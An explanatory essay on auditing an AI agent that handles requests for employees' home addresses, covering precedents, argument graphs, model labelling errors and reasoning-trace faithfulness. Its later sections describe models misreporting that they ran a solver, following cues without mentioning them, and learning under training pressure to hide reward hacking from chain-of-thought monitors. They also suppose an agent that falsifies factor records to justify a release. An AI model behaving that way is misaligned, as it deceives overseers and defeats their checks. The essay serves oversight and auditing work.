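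But the calculation is only the last step, and the graph does not show why the model wrote these arguments and left out others, or why it gave r1 a score of 0.8 and w2 only 0.4. If the model scores r1 higher whenever a request sounds urgent, the graph will show the higher score but not its cause. Nor will the graph show that an argument is missing if the model never considers whether the colleague fears the requester. The model can also get the facts wrong, as in the thalamus error. It misread the case, so the graph lacked the decisive objections, and the rule correctly calculated the score for surgery from that incomplete graph.

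Some researchers specify what the result is faithful to. Ng and colleagues call their system's prediction "faithful to the generated arguments". Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, promise faithful explanations of each verdict and describe the verdict as faithful to the arguments and scores that determine it. Neither claim covers where the arguments come from. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues train a model to write arguments by rewarding it when DF-QuAD's result matches the correct verdict. Such training can improve the verdicts, but it may also teach a model to write whatever arguments lead to the right number, including ones a careful reader would reject.

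ArgEval has an advantage here. Its scores are set before the system receives the case, so an urgent tone cannot change the score of r1. The tone can only affect whether the model decides that the condition for r1 is met, and a reviewer can check that decision against the original request. In an ArgLLM, the tone could influence every argument and every score. An auditor could test for this by rewording a request without changing its facts and comparing the graphs from the two versions.

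All of this assumes that the agent derives its decision from the graph. If it decides first and writes a graph afterwards, the calculation explains only the graph, and the agent might have decided the same way whatever the numbers were.

### Comparing the numbers with the precedents

Except in exact ties, a graph with scores always produces a decision, even in the 33 situations that the two precedents leave open. It can also contradict the precedents in situations they settle. With r1 at 0.8, w1 and w3 at 0.5, and w2 at 0.4, the graph reproduces the outcomes of both precedents. But under precedent 2, w3 alone is a sufficient reason to withhold the address, while in the graph r1 outweighs w3 by 0.8 to 0.5. It also outweighs w3 combined with either w1 or w2. The graph therefore contradicts three of the 16 forced decisions, and after the reviewer raises r1 to 0.9, it contradicts four.

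The company can correct this by leaving r1 at 0.8 and raising w3 to 0.85, which makes the graph agree with all 16. This check is worth running whenever someone changes a score, because it takes only a few calculations and uses the stated reasons, which the graph otherwise ignores.

However, agreement with the precedents does not give the other answers any authority. Suppose someone asks for an address that their job requires (r2, scored at 0.5), and the colleague has asked for privacy (w2, at 0.4). The root comes to 0.55, and the agent releases the address. The first row of the earlier table has the same number, but there precedent 1 requires release. No reviewer has ever ruled on whether someone's job outweighs a colleague's request for privacy, so the answer here comes entirely from the two scores.

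A middle range for uncertain cases only partly helps. Freedman and colleagues' 2026 system returns "uncertain" if the final strength falls between two thresholds. If the company set these at 0.4 and 0.6, every result in the earlier table would go to a reviewer, including the one that precedent 1 already settles. But a request with r2 at 0.5 and no opposing argument would score 0.75 and go through, even if the model had failed to generate an objection. A score near 0.5 means that the listed arguments are closely balanced. It doesn't show whether the case is open, meaning that nobody with authority has decided it. The agent's log should record both the score and whether a precedent settles the case, so that a reviewer can tell which of them led the agent to send an address.

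## Using a language model to find the factors in a text

The precedent check and the argument graph both start from a list of factors, and the office example has so far assumed that this list is correct. In practice, someone has to read each request and decide whether, say, two days of silence mean a colleague's safety is at stake (r1). A company whose agent handles thousands of requests a week will probably give this job to another language model.

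### From hand-coding to labelling by model

The older systems relied on experts to identify factors. Describing CATO's 148 cases by 26 factors took 3,848 yes-or-no judgments, each by someone who understood trade secret law. Researchers call this dependence the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Ashley (2026), in *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation*, describes hand-built models like HYPO as passé but keeps their factors. A prompt that explains the factors can help a language model find them in a case, estimate how strong they are, and use them in an argument.

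The simplest method is to give the model the text and the whole catalogue, and ask which factors the text states or clearly implies. Alternatively, a program can prompt the model about one factor at a time, with a definition and examples, and accept only "yes" or "no".

*Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) tested the second method on the German law against incitement to hatred. A legal researcher drew the offence as a tree of yes-or-no questions, which took seven to eight hours, including refinement on about 50 practice cases. A language model then answered each question about a social media post, and a program combined the answers. With the three best models, 80% to 86% of the posts this system flagged were illegal according to the test labels, and it found 82% to 89% of all the illegal posts. When the same models received the law and definitions in one long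 prompt and classified each post directly, only 34% to 49% of the posts they flagged were illegal. They tended to flag offensive but lawful posts. Von Cossel is affiliated with the company behind the method, but the difference is large and the comparison used the same posts.

### How labelling errors add up

Suppose a model labels each factor correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. It would then label all six office factors correctly in 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of requests. It would label all 26 of CATO's factors correctly in 0.95²⁶, or about 26%, of cases, which is about 39 of the 148. To get all six office factors right in 95% of requests, the model would have to label each one correctly 99.1% of the time.

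Errors are rarely independent, because one vague request can cause several at once. If the model averages 95% accuracy across the six factors, the share of fully correct records could be between 70% and 95%. It would be 70% if no request contained more than one error, and 95% if every request with an error had all six factors wrong.

An average can also hide a complete failure on a rare factor. Suppose one request in twenty comes from someone whom the subject fears (w4). A model that never marks w4 is right about it 95% of the time but misses every such request. Something similar happened in von Cossel's test with GPT-5 mini, where the system classified 92% of the posts correctly but found only 14% of the illegal ones. An auditor should therefore measure both precision (the share of the model's marks that are correct) and recall (the share of real occurrences that the model finds) for each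 factor.

However, many errors do not change the decision. The silent colleague's case contains r1 and w1, and precedent 1 forces release. The table shows how each possible single error would affect that decision.

| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| r1 (safety) missed | Nothing favours release, so the agent withholds the address |
| r2 (job needs it) added | Still release |
| r3 (already known) added | Still release |
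| w1 (sensitive) missed | Still release |
| w2 (asked for privacy) added | Still release |
| w3 (unverified) added | Precedent 2 forces the agent to withhold the address |

Only the labels for r1 and w3 affect the decision here, so about 90% of the time the agent reaches the decision that the precedents require, even though its whole record is correct only 74% of the time.

An error in a precedent does more damage because it also affects later cases. If the model had missed the request for privacy (w2) in precedent 1, that precedent would force release in four situations instead of 12.

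### A correct rule with a wrong input

Dutch bankruptcy law allows the person who manages a bankrupt estate to undo certain transactions that harmed the creditors. For example, a company director might sell the company car to himself months before the bankruptcy and deduct the price from a loan he says he made to the company. One condition is that the debtor knew, or should have known, that the transaction would harm the creditors. In *Machina Pauliana*, Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026) wrote this rule as a program, with help from an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar. Language models read the facts of each case and supplied the program's inputs, such as the dates and whether the transaction was voluntary.

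In one case, all three models tested found the debtor's knowledge unproven. The program applied the rule correctly to this input and concluded that the transaction should stand. The court had decided the opposite, treating the debtor's knowledge as established because nobody had sufficiently disputed it. This was hard to infer from the text the models received, so a better model might have made the same mistake. An office agent has the same problem if the decisive fact came up in a phone call but isn't in the written request.

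One model's explanation also wrongly placed a 2005 transaction within a year of a 2009 bankruptcy. The program compared the dates itself and rejected the claim, but it remained in the explanation. Anyone who read only the explanation would have seen a reason that played no part in the verdict.

The system reached the right verdict in six or seven of ten cases, depending on the model. Most of these cases came from a journal that publishes legally noteworthy judgments, so they were probably harder than average. The models did well at determining whether a transaction was voluntary. But they found only 20% to 60% of the knowledge-related conditions that were met, and at most 16% of those they marked as met were correct. When one of the same models only had to detect whether a judgment ruled on knowledge, it found 92% of the judgments that did. Recognising that a text discusses a factor is evidently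 much easier than deciding whether the factor applies.

Giving the models earlier judgments to compare made no clear difference to these scores. In one case, two models cited the same judgment but reached opposite conclusions about whether the creditors had suffered, so a genuine and relevant citation is weak evidence that a label is correct.

Von Cossel's system is similarly fragile. If the model wrongly answers "no" to one mandatory question, the program clears the post regardless of the other answers. An argument graph with scores is less sensitive to such errors, because a missing argument may shift the total without changing the decision, but the error can also be harder to notice.

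### Assumptions that the text does not contain

Marking a factor often means adding an assumption. The team leader's message mentions two days of silence, but r1 requires that someone's safety is at stake. Connecting the two takes an assumption, for instance that this colleague would normally have replied.

In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) examined this step in confidentiality agreements. One clause allows a company to use information only for the purpose for which the other side disclosed it. This limits the company to purposes stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, but many lawyers would draw that conclusion from the clause alone. The researchers relabelled 400 such examples by strict logic. In 89 of them, the clause settled the question under the original labels but not under the new ones. People find this difficult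 too, and the two annotators agreed on only 81% of the examples.

Five language models then translated clauses and conclusions into logical formulas. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of formulas can all be true together, worked out what followed. The models often added assumptions with no basis in the text. In one example, the clause only required each party to return materials on request, but the translation added rules about permissions and about obligations that outlast the contract. The solver gave the right answer 74.5% of the time with translations by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and between 42% and 60% of the time with those by the other four models. Always answering "undetermined" would have scored 48%.

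All five models scored higher when they themselves worked out the answer from the formulas, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 83%. But the prompt had told them to run the solver, and they sometimes reported a definite answer as if they had run it, when the real solver returned "undetermined" for the same formulas. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". Its rate ranged from 15.3% for one model to 52.5% for another, though the higher figure drops to 28.6% if that model's unusable translations are excluded. An agent could also report that it had checked a decision against the precedents when it had only guessed the result. The company should run the check in a separate program and keep that program's output.

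Wang and colleagues also propose using the solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the answer, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. The office could do the same with r1, by asking a reviewer to accept or reject the assumption that two days of silence from this colleague suggests danger. Recording the reviewer's decision would also set a precedent for when r1 applies.

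### Comparing cases once the labels are right

A language model could also be given the old and new cases and asked to do the whole comparison, instead of only labelling the factors. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026) tested the comparison separately from the labelling by giving models factors that were already correct. Each problem had a new trade secret case and a precedent, with four factors each, and most also included a hierarchy like CATO's. Each task had 253 problems, and a program calculated the right answers. Five of the six models were reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

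| Task | Five reasoning models | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|
| List every difference that could distinguish the precedent | 100% | 100% |
| Decide whether a given difference can be emphasised, and whether it can be downplayed | 65–92% | 30% |
| List every difference that can be emphasised and cannot be downplayed | 11–34% | 0% |

The last task counts an answer as correct only if the whole list is right, so errors add up here too, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole drop. GPT-5 judged single differences correctly 92% of the time. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight differences, and at that rate GPT-5 would have judged all eight correctly about half the time, but no model scored above 34% on this task.

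The models also tended to write more when they were wrong. On the second task, GPT-5's reasoning was 45% longer for incorrect answers than for correct ones, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a long analysis is careful.

The earlier *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) tested how well eight models could write three-step arguments like HYPO's, again from ready-made lists of factors. The models seldom invented factors, but in the standard test they mentioned only 42% to 85% of those available. This is a problem for an auditor because a missing factor is harder to notice than an invented one. In another 30 problems, the new case shared no factor with either precedent, and the prompt told the models to stop if they found this. GPT-4o stopped 87% of the time, but three models never did and argued from similarities that did not exist.

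Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. But once a short program has the labels, it can already list and compare differences without error, so the company can use a language model only to interpret text.

### Noticing what matters

A labelling model is told which factors to look for, but an agent that receives an ordinary e-mail has to notice by itself that something in it matters. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that this is a separate moral skill, which they call moral sensitivity. For example, someone who comes across an injured person in the street sees at once that the injury matters and the day of the week does not. Most tests of moral reasoning use short dilemmas from which an author has already removed the irrelevant details. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues think such tests therefore reveal little about whether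 a model can pick out the relevant details itself.

Two experiments compared six models with members of the public. The participants and the models listed the morally relevant features of a situation, weighed them and reached a conclusion. Nearly 600 other people per experiment then judged pairs of answers. With 12 published dilemmas, four of the six models were significantly better than the human participants at identifying the relevant features, and none was worse. With 12 new stories that mixed relevant and irrelevant details, three models were significantly worse and none was better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score, equivalent to winning about 41% of its comparisons with the human answers.

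The reversal has more than one possible explanation. The published dilemmas may have been in the models' training data, as Kilov and colleagues acknowledge, so the stories could have been harder for the models because they were unfamiliar as well as less tidily described. The researchers also selected the best human answer to each story. Professional philosophers did no better than the public, which could mean that the judges couldn't recognise expertise or that the task didn't require it. All six models are now old.

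Even so, the argument points to a gap in an audit based on factors. If a company tests its agent with requests written from the catalogue, each request contains r1 or w2 in recognisable form and little else. The agent may weigh these factors well but overlook, in a long e-mail thread, a sentence about a manager who followed an employee home. The auditor should also use real, untidy requests, and ask the agent which facts matter before showing it the catalogue. If the agent mentions something important that the catalogue lacks, the auditor could add it as a new factor.

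### Leaving past cases as text

*Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) leaves past cases as ordinary text, with no factors labelled, and assigns a language model to each one. The new case is still given as a list of factors. Each model first checks whether this list covers everything relevant in its old case. If so, it identifies which of the listed factors the old case contains. A program then uses the results to build an AA-CBR graph and calculate the outcome.

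Using language models to find the factors saves the company from labelling its archive in advance. If reviewers add a factor to the catalogue, the models check the old cases for it from then on, so nobody has to relabel those cases. The texts can also stay private, because each model reports only factors that were already in the catalogue.

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues tested the method on invented credit card applications with ten possible factors. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the result of running AA-CBR on the true factors. When the new case had only six factors, the method with GPT-4o was correct 24% or 46% of the time, depending on the default outcome. Putting all the cases into a single prompt worked better, at 54% to 64%. When the new case had all ten factors, the method was correct 96% to 98% of the time, while the single prompt scored between 18% and 80%.

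The high scores come from the easiest condition, in which the list contains all ten factors. That list covers every old case, so calling a case relevant is always correct, and the models tended to do that anyway. With six factors on the list, only about one old case in sixteen is relevant. Even for relevant cases, the models extracted the factors correctly only about 80% of the time, although the researchers had kept only texts from which a model had already recovered the right factors once.

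The method is also much harder to inspect. The final graph is open to view, but Fungwacharakorn and colleagues describe the two steps before it as black boxes. The system works out an old case's factors again for every new case, so it might find w2 in precedent 1 when deciding one case but not when deciding the next. A reviewer who finds the mistake has no permanent record to correct. The model can also call an old case irrelevant without naming the fact that made the difference, which a colleague would need in order to challenge the decision. Using a single prompt is even less transparent. In the experiments, the models sometimes counted the factors on each side, although the prompt told them not to consider which side a factor favoured.

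Comparing whole texts could still be a useful check on the labels. If two requests have the same labels but a model given both full texts rates them as different, a reviewer should find out why, because the catalogue may be missing a factor.

### Checking the labels

An auditor can start with **double labelling**, in which two people or models label the same request separately and a reviewer settles any disagreement. Suppose both labellers are right 95% of the time on each factor, with independent errors. They will disagree about at least one of the six factors in 45% of requests, and make the same mistake in only about 1.5%. Double labelling is thorough, but it more than doubles the work. The 1.5% figure is also too low for language models. All three of Boven and colleagues' models made the same mistake about the debtor's knowledge, and any two of them would have missed it, so pairing a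 model with a person is safer.

The auditor also needs **a sample labelled by people** who have not seen the model's answers. Boven and colleagues used 100 judgments to check how well models identified the issues a court had ruled on. A random sample of 100 requests would contain only about five with a factor as rare as w4, too few to estimate how many the model misses. Adding requests in which w4 is especially likely, such as those about employees who have made a complaint, would help.

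The sample should include the difficult cases. Von Cossel's main results exclude 132 of 1,000 posts because the two lay annotators disagreed about them. On a subset of 102 posts labelled by an expert, the best model's precision was 62%, compared with 86% in the main test. Only nine of the 102 posts were illegal, so the 62% is very uncertain, but removing disagreements probably made the main test easier.

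Some requests should be written specifically for the test. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) recommends passages that change the legal facts and not just the wording, for example by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures. In the office, a message could mention that one colleague has asked for privacy and then request a different colleague's address. A model that marks w2 for this message is responding to the mention of privacy regardless of who asked for it.

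Finally, the auditor can test **whether an error would change the outcome** by reversing one label at a time and rerunning the precedent check. This takes six runs for the office catalogue and 26 for CATO's. In the silent colleague's case, only reversing r1 or w3 changes the result, so a reviewer need only confirm that there is reason to fear for her safety and that the requester is verified. If two labellers check every request and a reviewer looks only at their disagreements about these two factors, the share of cases like this one that need review falls from 45% to 18%.

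The same test works on precedents. The auditor reverses each label in precedent 1 and counts how many of the 49 situations change. A wrong label in a precedent affects every later request that relies on it, so before the company adopts a precedent, a person should check all of its labels against the original request.

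## What the agent's own reasoning trace adds and leaves out

A factor record can contain only what is in the catalogue, however carefully people check it. The agent writes its reasoning trace freely while working towards an answer, so the trace may include facts, doubts and alternatives that no factor covers. An auditor who can read the trace also needs to know what it leaves out.

### Two accounts of one decision

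In the silent colleague's case, the factor record contains safety (r1), the sensitivity of the address (w1), the outcome (release) and the stated reason (r1). The agent's trace might read like this:

> Nobody has heard from her since Wednesday, and she usually replies within the hour. Something may have happened. Home addresses are confidential. I could ask the personnel department for a welfare check, but it's Friday evening and they are closed until Monday. The team leader has worked with her for six years. I'll send the address.

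A reviewer can learn from the trace why two days of silence counted as a safety matter and why the agent rejected a welfare check. The trace also includes the team leader's six years with the colleague, which no factor in the catalogue covers. If the reviewer thinks this should matter, the company can add a factor for it. Traces sometimes contain information that an agent hides from the people it writes to, as some did in Taraz and colleagues' Slack experiment.

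But a trace doesn't commit the agent to anything in the next case. Suppose a team leader who joined last month makes the same request about another silent colleague, and the agent withholds the address because it is confidential. The factor record again contains r1 and w1, so the check reports that this decision contradicts precedent 1. The two traces alone don't show whether the agent has contradicted itself, because the six years may have been essential to the first decision or the agent may have mentioned them in passing. Lawyers distinguish the reason a decision rests on from the judge's other remarks (*obiter dicta*), which they don't treat as binding, but a trace mixes the two. A reviewer can decide which reason was sufficient and record it as a precedent, but then the commitment comes from the reviewer, not the trace.

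Omissions are also harder to see in a trace. The factor record has an entry for each of the six factors, so a reviewer can check the "no" beside w2 (asked for privacy) against the personnel file. The trace above contains nothing about privacy requests. The agent may have looked and found none, forgotten to look, or found one and ignored it.

### Considerations missing from the trace

To measure such omissions, someone has to list in advance what a good trace would contain. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each of 1,000 dilemmas. Some criteria concern the logic or the advice, but the largest group covers whether the reasoning identifies a particular consideration. A language model then judged whether 14 models' traces for half of the dilemmas met the criteria. It agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

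On average, the traces met 53% of the criteria for identifying considerations, with scores ranging from 32% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69% for two Qwen3 models. In one dilemma, an AI system has created versions of itself for mental health counselling and is deciding whether to hide their abilities from its designers. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote at length about the designers' trust but didn't mention any obligation to the patients who would rely on the system. A reader could easily have missed this too, but the judge caught it because an expert had listed the patients among the considerations. Although an agent can write a trace without a catalogue of considerations, an auditor needs something like one to find the gaps.

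The models' final answers met 69% of these criteria on average, more than their traces did. Part of this difference arises because some companies, including Google and OpenAI, release only summaries of their models' traces. But the six open-weight models, whose full traces were available, also scored between 4 and 22 percentage points higher in their final answers. These answers were longer, which gave the models more room to mention considerations. If a consideration first appears in the final answer, the model may have taken it into account silently, or it may have added it afterwards to make the answer look balanced. In the office, an auditor should be careful with any reason that appears in the agent's message to the team leader but not in its trace.

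Better models may not write fuller traces. In three of the five model families, the smallest model's traces scored highest overall. *MOREBENCH* suggests that larger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, while smaller ones have to spell it out. When the researchers adjusted the scores for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families.

### Whether the decision follows the trace

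A trace can omit a lot and still influence the decision. *MOREBENCH* tested this influence with 30 dilemmas, each offering a model two actions. Experts had written one trace of about 500 words in favour of each action. The researchers first recorded what three models chose after their own reasoning, then replaced that reasoning with an expert's trace and let the models choose again.

When the expert's trace supported the other action, the models changed their choice in 81% to 92% of cases. When it supported the action they had already chosen, they changed in only 1% to 10%. The paper concludes that traces are probably faithful in moral dilemmas of this kind. Elsewhere it calls them "moderately faithful", because models with better traces also tended to give better final answers (a correlation of 0.47). That correlation is weak evidence, because with only 14 models it could be due to chance,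 and it dropped to 0.21 without the adjustment for length. It also compares the quality of traces and answers across models, so it shows little about whether a particular trace matches the decision that followed it.

The replacement test is stronger evidence, but only that the models use what is in the trace. Suppose an urgently worded request leads the office agent to write a trace arguing for releasing the address, and the agent then follows that trace. If an auditor replaced it with an argument for withholding, the agent would probably withhold the address, so the trace would pass the test. But the trace doesn't mention the urgent wording that led the agent to write it.

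Replacing the whole trace also changes every step at once, including the conclusion, so a model could pass by reading only the last line. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) proposes the more precise test of changing one step that should matter and checking whether the answer changes as expected. For example, an auditor could edit the office trace so the personnel department is open. If the agent still sends the address without considering a welfare check, the closed department was probably not why it rejected that option.

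Traces also vary in how much they contribute to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer, and other work in which traces tended to be faithful when the model needed them to solve the task. An office agent may not need a trace to choose between r1 and w1, since there is nothing to calculate. Its trace may therefore be less reliable than one for a hard mathematics problem.

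### Mature language

Readers may also trust a trace because it sounds thoughtful. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself, which they call "moral ventriloquism". They asked 13 models about six well-known dilemmas, including one about a man who could steal a drug to save his dying wife. Language models then assigned each of more than 600 answers to one of the six stages in Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. People at stage 1 want to avoid punishment, those at stage 4 appeal to law and social order, and those at stages 5 and 6 appeal to abstract principles.

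About half of human adults reason mostly at stage 4, and about a fifth at stages 5 and 6. Of the models' answers, 86% were at stages 5 and 6. The average stage ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61 across dilemmas, and asking the models to reason step by step made no significant difference.

This doesn't show that the models aren't reasoning. A person who argued from principles in all six dilemmas would not seem to be merely imitating. Kasat and colleagues also admit that their argument may be circular, because training rewards the kind of language that Kohlberg's theory ranks highest. The judges had similar training, and no human annotators checked the stages.

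The comparison between justifications and choices is more relevant to an audit. The two broadly matched for most models, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, including gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Scout, justified their choices with high principles even though Kasat and colleagues considered the choices typical of stages 3 and 4. This mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg classified how people justify a choice, and people at any stage may decide for or against stealing the drug. The study also examined only the justifications in the models' answers, not their hidden traces.

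Still, if nearly every model writes this way, principled language gives an auditor very little information. The office agent could write that it must respect the colleague's dignity and autonomy while taking the danger to her seriously, and then either release the address or withhold it. A factor record reduces that sentence to r1 and w1, and the reviewer has to look at which one prevailed.

### Reasons given before and after a decision

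The company may have two texts about one decision, the trace and the explanation that the agent gives afterwards. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compared the step-by-step reasoning that models wrote before a choice with the reasons they gave after choosing in a separate condition. It used 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model has to choose whom to save.

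Another language model sorted the reasons into 16 types, half about consequences, such as saving the most lives, and half about duties, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. The table shows averages across all the models. The last row covers only the dilemmas in which one group was larger.

| | Reasons first | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons about consequences | 52.6% | 61.5% |
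| Reasons about duties | 47.4% | 38.5% |
| Saved the larger group | 79.2% | 64.1% |

On average, even the reasoning traces contained slightly more reasons about consequences than about duties. Samway and colleagues' summary, that traces favour duties and later explanations favour consequences, is therefore stronger than the averages support. Duties clearly led in the traces only for some dilemmas, such as those about whether to save men or women, where they made up 57% of the reasons in the traces and 50% of those in the later explanations.

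The two columns also come from separate runs in which the models often made different choices, so they aren't two accounts of the same decision. The models' explanations mentioned consequences more when the models decided first, even though they saved the larger group less often in those runs. Samway and colleagues suspect that models deciding without written reasoning rely on associations from their training data and then construct a justification. If so, an office agent might weigh a colleague's right to privacy in its trace and later tell her that the disclosure was for the best. If she objected to that explanation, she would be challenging a reason that had little to do with the decision.

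Reasons in the traces also matched the choices better than explanations given afterwards. For instance, models that cited the number of lives more often in their traces saved the larger group more often, and this link was weaker for later explanations. This compares models with one another, not individual decisions, but it supports giving the trace more weight than a later explanation. In a factor record, a company should therefore use the reason the agent gave at the time of the decision, and mark any reason it gave later.

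The lean towards duties may not apply to current agents. The study paired six reasoning models with similar models that reason only when asked. In five of the six pairs, a larger share of the reasoning model's reasons were about consequences.

### Influences the trace doesn't mention

Researchers have known since 2023 that a model can follow a cue without mentioning it in its reasoning trace. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an early experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who reordered the options in multiple-choice questions to favour one answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that answer, but their traces never mentioned the order. When the favoured answer was wrong, the models wrote detailed justifications for it. The problem persists in reasoning models, which acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time in a 2025 study cited in *From Decorative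 to Load-Bearing* (2026).

In these experiments, a model could often use the cue without working anything out. Research from 2026 is more mixed. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) gave eleven models hints that they first had to decode, for example by multiplying long numbers or solving a logic puzzle. No model silently followed any kind of hint more than 30% of the time, even when it could have decoded the hint without writing anything. However, nobody had told the models to conceal what they were doing.

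Preferences are closer to what an office agent encounters. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 reasoning models on cues about what somebody wanted, and counted how often the answer followed the preference when the trace contained no decision to follow it. Each model received the cues through two channels, which gave 30 comparisons between explicit and implicit cues. Under one set of instructions, models followed implicit cues without a decision in the trace clearly more often than explicit ones in 26 of the 30 comparisons.

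If a director tells the agent to release addresses without delay, the agent will probably mention this in its trace. If the agent only reads an old e-mail thread in which the director complains about slow answers, it may become more willing to release addresses without writing why. The second case is harder for an auditor to notice because the e-mail contains no instruction to search for.

Whether a model will use a hint may also be settled before it writes a word. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment with probes, simple programs that predict something from a model's internal activity. Before the trace began, probes predicted whether the model would use a hint as accurately as another language model that had read the whole trace.

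Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls the science of AI reasoning far from settled, and these results fit that description. For now, an auditor can treat an influence that the trace mentions as a good lead. If the trace doesn't mention an influence, that is much weaker evidence that the influence was absent, especially for tone, status and implied wishes, which an agent can respond to without any written reasoning.

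### Training an agent to look good

Traces are still useful for catching misbehaviour. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had one language model read another's trace to look for reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. This could work far better than watching only the model's actions and outputs, even when the monitor was the weaker model. Penalising the model whenever the monitor found a planned shortcut improved its behaviour when the training was light. But *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on the paper, explains that under enough training pressure, models learn to write traces that hide their intentions.

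Google found a similar effect in a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, according to a passage from its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, so someone who read only the traces would have thought the model was improving. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

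In a comparable run without this pressure on the written reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure probably caused the change. It was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, and it involved shortcuts rather than value tradeoffs.

The same could happen to factor records if a company trained its agent to produce ones that reviewers approve of. This is an inference, because neither OpenAI nor Google tested such records. Factor records are probably easier to fake than traces, because a trace has to remain plausible over hundreds of words, while a record in the office example contains only six yes-or-no entries, an outcome and a reason. An agent that wants to release an address can mark r1 and leave out w3 (unverified). Precedent 1, in which safety outweighed both w1 and w2, then requires release.

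Unlike a trace, a factor record has entries that someone else can check against the request, the personnel file or the log-in data, so a false "no" beside w3 is fairly easy to expose. These checks don't help if the record is accurate but leaves out the agent's actual reason. Suppose the agent releases an address because the requester is a director, but there is also a real concern for the colleague's safety. The agent marks that concern, r1, and gives it as its reason. Every entry is correct and the precedent check finds nothing wrong.

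The company can reduce this risk by rewarding the agent for good decisions and never for tidy records or traces. It can also have a separate model label the factors, one that isn't rewarded when the agent passes the check. Reviewers should then compare the two accounts. If the trace repeatedly mentions the requester's rank but the record lists only r1, they have a reason to run the request again with a junior employee's name on it. But if training has taught the agent to keep rank out of its traces, the comparison won't reveal rank's influence, and reviewers will have to vary the requester's rank without that hint.

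## Testing whether the stated priorities predict behaviour

Neither a factor record nor a trace has to reveal that an agent's stated reason is false, but the agent's later behaviour might. An agent that released one address because someone was in danger should release others for the same reason, whoever asks. An auditor can therefore treat the priority ordering as a set of predictions and test them in four steps:

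1. Collect the agent's decisions, with the reasons it gave at the time, and derive the ordering. This collection should include decisions that no reviewer has approved, because the aim is to predict the agent and not to guide it.
2. Write down what the ordering predicts for each new situation before running anything.
3. Write requests that contain the right factors, and run the agent on them in a copy of the office system, with invented staff and a working e-mail tool.
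4. Compare what the agent did with the predictions.

### A test for the office agent

Suppose the records contain only precedents 1 and 2. With ten wordings of each of the 49 two-sided situations and five samples per wording, the test takes 2,450 runs. The precedents settle 16 situations, but two of these are the situations in which the precedents were set, so the ordering makes 14 new predictions, covering 700 runs.

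Only nine of the 14 test the stated reasons, because the result model, which ignores reasons, already settles the other five. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) isolates the contribution of explanations in a similar way. A predictor guesses a model's next answer first without the model's explanation and then with it, and any improvement is what the explanation added. Karvonen and colleagues tried this with five predicting models, and explanations from ordinary models helped none of them. Explanations from models with extra training helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because those explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

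The auditor should also compare the ordering with a cruder rule that just counts the factors on each side. An agent following that rule would agree with four of the nine predictions, tie on four and disagree on one. The disagreement is over r1 (safety) against w1 (sensitive) and w2 (asked for privacy), the same factors as in last month's refusal. It makes sense to run this situation and the four ties more often than the others. This situation is also a fair test because it is only one factor away from precedent 1, and Mayne and colleagues found that explanations help less with prediction as the new case moves further from the one explained.

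The other 33 situations are open, so the ordering predicts nothing about them directly, but they are still useful for a weaker test. The 49 situations include 126 pairs that differ by exactly one factor. In 63 of these pairs the extra factor favours release, so adding it should never lower the release rate. In the other 63 it favours withholding, so adding it should never raise the rate.

A reversal can come from an error in the catalogue rather than inconsistency in the agent. If an unverified requester writes that everyone in the office already has the address (r3), the agent may find this suspicious and release the address less often. In that case, r3 should not be listed as always favouring release.

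Finally, the auditor can add the 14 situations with factors on only one side. If the agent often withholds an address when nothing counts against releasing it, something outside the catalogue is affecting its decisions, and the other results will be hard to interpret.

### Contradiction or noise

Suppose the agent releases the address in 70% of 50 runs, but in only 50% of another 50 runs after the auditor adds a factor favouring release. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of (0.7 × 0.3 / 50) + (0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 0.096. The gap of 0.20 is about two standard errors, which usually counts as evidence of a real difference.

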